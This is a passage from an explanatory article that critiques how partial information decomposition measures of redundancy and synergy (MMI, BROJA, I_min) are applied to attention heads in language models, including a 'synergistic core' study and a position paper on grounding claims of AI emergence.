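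On the other hand, it isn't obvious that middle layers should matter more. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers removed middle layers with little loss, and argue that those studies used tasks that need little integration of information. A fairer test of synergy would disturb the most synergistic heads in each layer, then disturb an equal number of other heads in the same layer and compare the damage. Niyigaba and colleagues made a similar comparison for their correlation networks, using random heads matched by layer.

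### The dispute over redundancy

The main objection to $I_{\min}$ is that it compares only amounts of information, so it can count different information as redundant. In a simple example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent coin tosses and the target is a copy of both results, so it contains 2 bits. Each source seems to carry its own bit, but $I_{\min}$ gives 1 bit of redundancy because each source provides 1 bit about the target. MMI gives the same result.

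| Measure | Redundant | Unique to each source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I_{\min}$ and MMI | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

BROJA, the alternative in the table, is named after its inventors' initials. It bases unique information on how much better one source would serve someone making decisions about the target than the other would. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) find in their review, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, that BROJA satisfies more of the properties researchers have proposed than any other measure. However, it works only for two sources, and critics say it can overstate redundancy by making the sources look more correlated than they are.

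Some researchers defend the 1 bit of redundancy on the grounds that we could rename the target's four equally likely values A, B, C and D without changing any probabilities. After the renaming, nothing marks one half of the target as belonging to $X_1$, and each source rules out two of the four values. Whether the sources then provide the same information depends on whether the labels matter.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and no consensus. More work may not produce a consensus, because some of the requirements for a measure conflict. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved an early result of this kind. In its current form, the theorem says that for three or more sources, no measure that meets two basic conditions nearly everyone accepts can also satisfy all three of the following requirements. Every part must be non-negative, the results must not depend on the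 labels, and independent sources must have no redundancy in the copy example.

The choice of measure affects synergy. The data fix the difference $S - R$, so a measure that gives higher redundancy must also give higher synergy. Redundancy can't exceed the information that the less informative source carries, and MMI sets redundancy equal to that limit. MMI therefore gives the highest synergy that the data allow.

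Several measures, including MMI and BROJA, agree for Gaussian variables when there are two sources and the target is a single number. Integrated information decomposition doesn't meet this condition, because its target is the next state of two components. That target can be a copy of the sources, as in the disputed example.

To see what follows, take two unrelated units, each of which is +1 or −1 and always keeps its value. Together they carry 2 bits about their next state, and there is no relation between them to find. Zhang and colleagues' version of MMI gives these terms:

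| Now → next | Bits |
|---|---|
| Unique to a unit → unique to the same unit | +1 for each unit |
| Redundant → synergistic | +1 |
| Synergistic → redundant | +1 |
| Unique to a unit → synergistic | −1 for each unit |
| Synergistic → unique to a unit | −1 for each unit |
| Synergistic → synergistic | +2 |
| All others | 0 |

The terms correctly add up to 2 bits, but Syn→Syn is 2 and Red→Red is 0. The study's scoring method would therefore rate these unrelated units as synergistic as possible. If redundancy about the joint state is instead 0, as it is under BROJA, Syn→Syn is also 0 and only the two unique terms are nonzero.

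The same thing happens with less predictable components. Under MMI, Syn→Syn for two unrelated heads is twice the smaller of the two amounts of information that the heads carry about their own next values. If the length of each head's output has a correlation of 0.8 with its length at the next token, each head carries 0.74 bits under the Gaussian assumption, and MMI assigns the pair 1.47 bits of synergy.

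This could undermine the finding of a synergistic core, depending on which measure the researchers used. Their Methods section gives $I_{\min}$, but Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, say the study used MMI, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. If the study did use MMI, middle-layer heads might score high because their activity is steady and fairly independent, while heads in the early and late layers score low because their activity rises and falls together.

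The published results neither rule this out nor show that it happened. A simple check would be to pair one head's record with another head's record from a different prompt. Any synergy that remained couldn't come from one head influencing the other. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing synergy with shuffled data for a similar reason, and because estimates from limited data tend to be too high.

### Groups of more than two

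A group of components can also have synergy when no pair within it does. Suppose three independent units $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the output is their product, $abc$. Any two units carry 0 bits about the output, while all three together carry 1 bit. A method that examines only pairs will therefore miss the synergy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may miss such groups.

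A different problem is that averaging over partners hides components that act through only one or two others, as head 4.11 does. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so a head with 1 bit of synergy with a single partner and none with the others has an average of 1/1,151, or less than 0.001 bits. It will rank far below a head that has modest synergy with every other head. The table of pairs still contains the 1 bit, so a researcher looking for specific relations should start there.

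Decomposing larger groups quickly becomes impractical. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports that two sources give four parts but three give 18, because information can also be redundant between, for example, one source and a combination of the other two. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit for a full decomposition at about five sources.

*O-information* is a summary that takes less computation for large groups. It gives a single number for the balance between redundancy and synergy, so a group with a lot of both can get the same value as a group with neither.

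### Grounding claims of emergence

In an October 2026 position paper, Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should use information decomposition to decide when an AI system is "more than the sum of its parts". They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They apply this criterion to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

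One of their tests needs no definition of redundancy. It takes a summary $V$ of the whole system, computed from its parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and compares how well $V$ predicts its own future with how well the parts predict it separately:

$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

For the two units whose product never changes, let $V$ be the product. Its current value predicts its next value perfectly and neither unit predicts it, so $\Psi = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ bit. A negative value is inconclusive, because the sum counts redundant information more than once. If three units are identical and never change, and $V$ is their common value, $\Psi = 1 - 3 = -2$ bits. Such redundancy could easily hide synergy elsewhere in a larger system.

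The proposal would improve on informal claims, since it requires researchers to name the parts, the target and the time scale. But the criterion is easy to meet. The sum $a + b$ carries at least half a bit of synergy, so a system that only adds its parts can pass the test for emergence. Riedl and Rosas say "only if", so they could reply that synergy is necessary for emergence but not sufficient. In that case, the criterion can only rule out claims of emergence.

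Their main example also fits the criterion poorly, because the synergistic-core study measured information about the heads' own next lengths rather than about a task outcome. Its experiments with noise and training involve a task, but they show that a set of heads matters without showing that the information in those heads is synergistic.

Riedl and Rosas anticipate the objection that simpler measures are enough. They argue that the decomposition helps researchers work out what each of those measures captures, and they don't want it to replace them. They also accept that no definition of redundancy is best for every purpose. In their guidelines, they recommend that researchers report results with two measures that can disagree, and check that their software gives the right answer on simple systems such as the copy example. They describe the kind of pairwise ranking used in the synergistic-core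 study as "blind to high-order" synergy, and call for ablation to support any causal claim.

For small systems, they recommend the full decomposition, perhaps after combining heads into a few functional groups. With the logit difference as the target, this would measure synergy about the model's answer. The Mary and John circuit has seven groups of heads, so a researcher would still have to merge some groups or leave some out.
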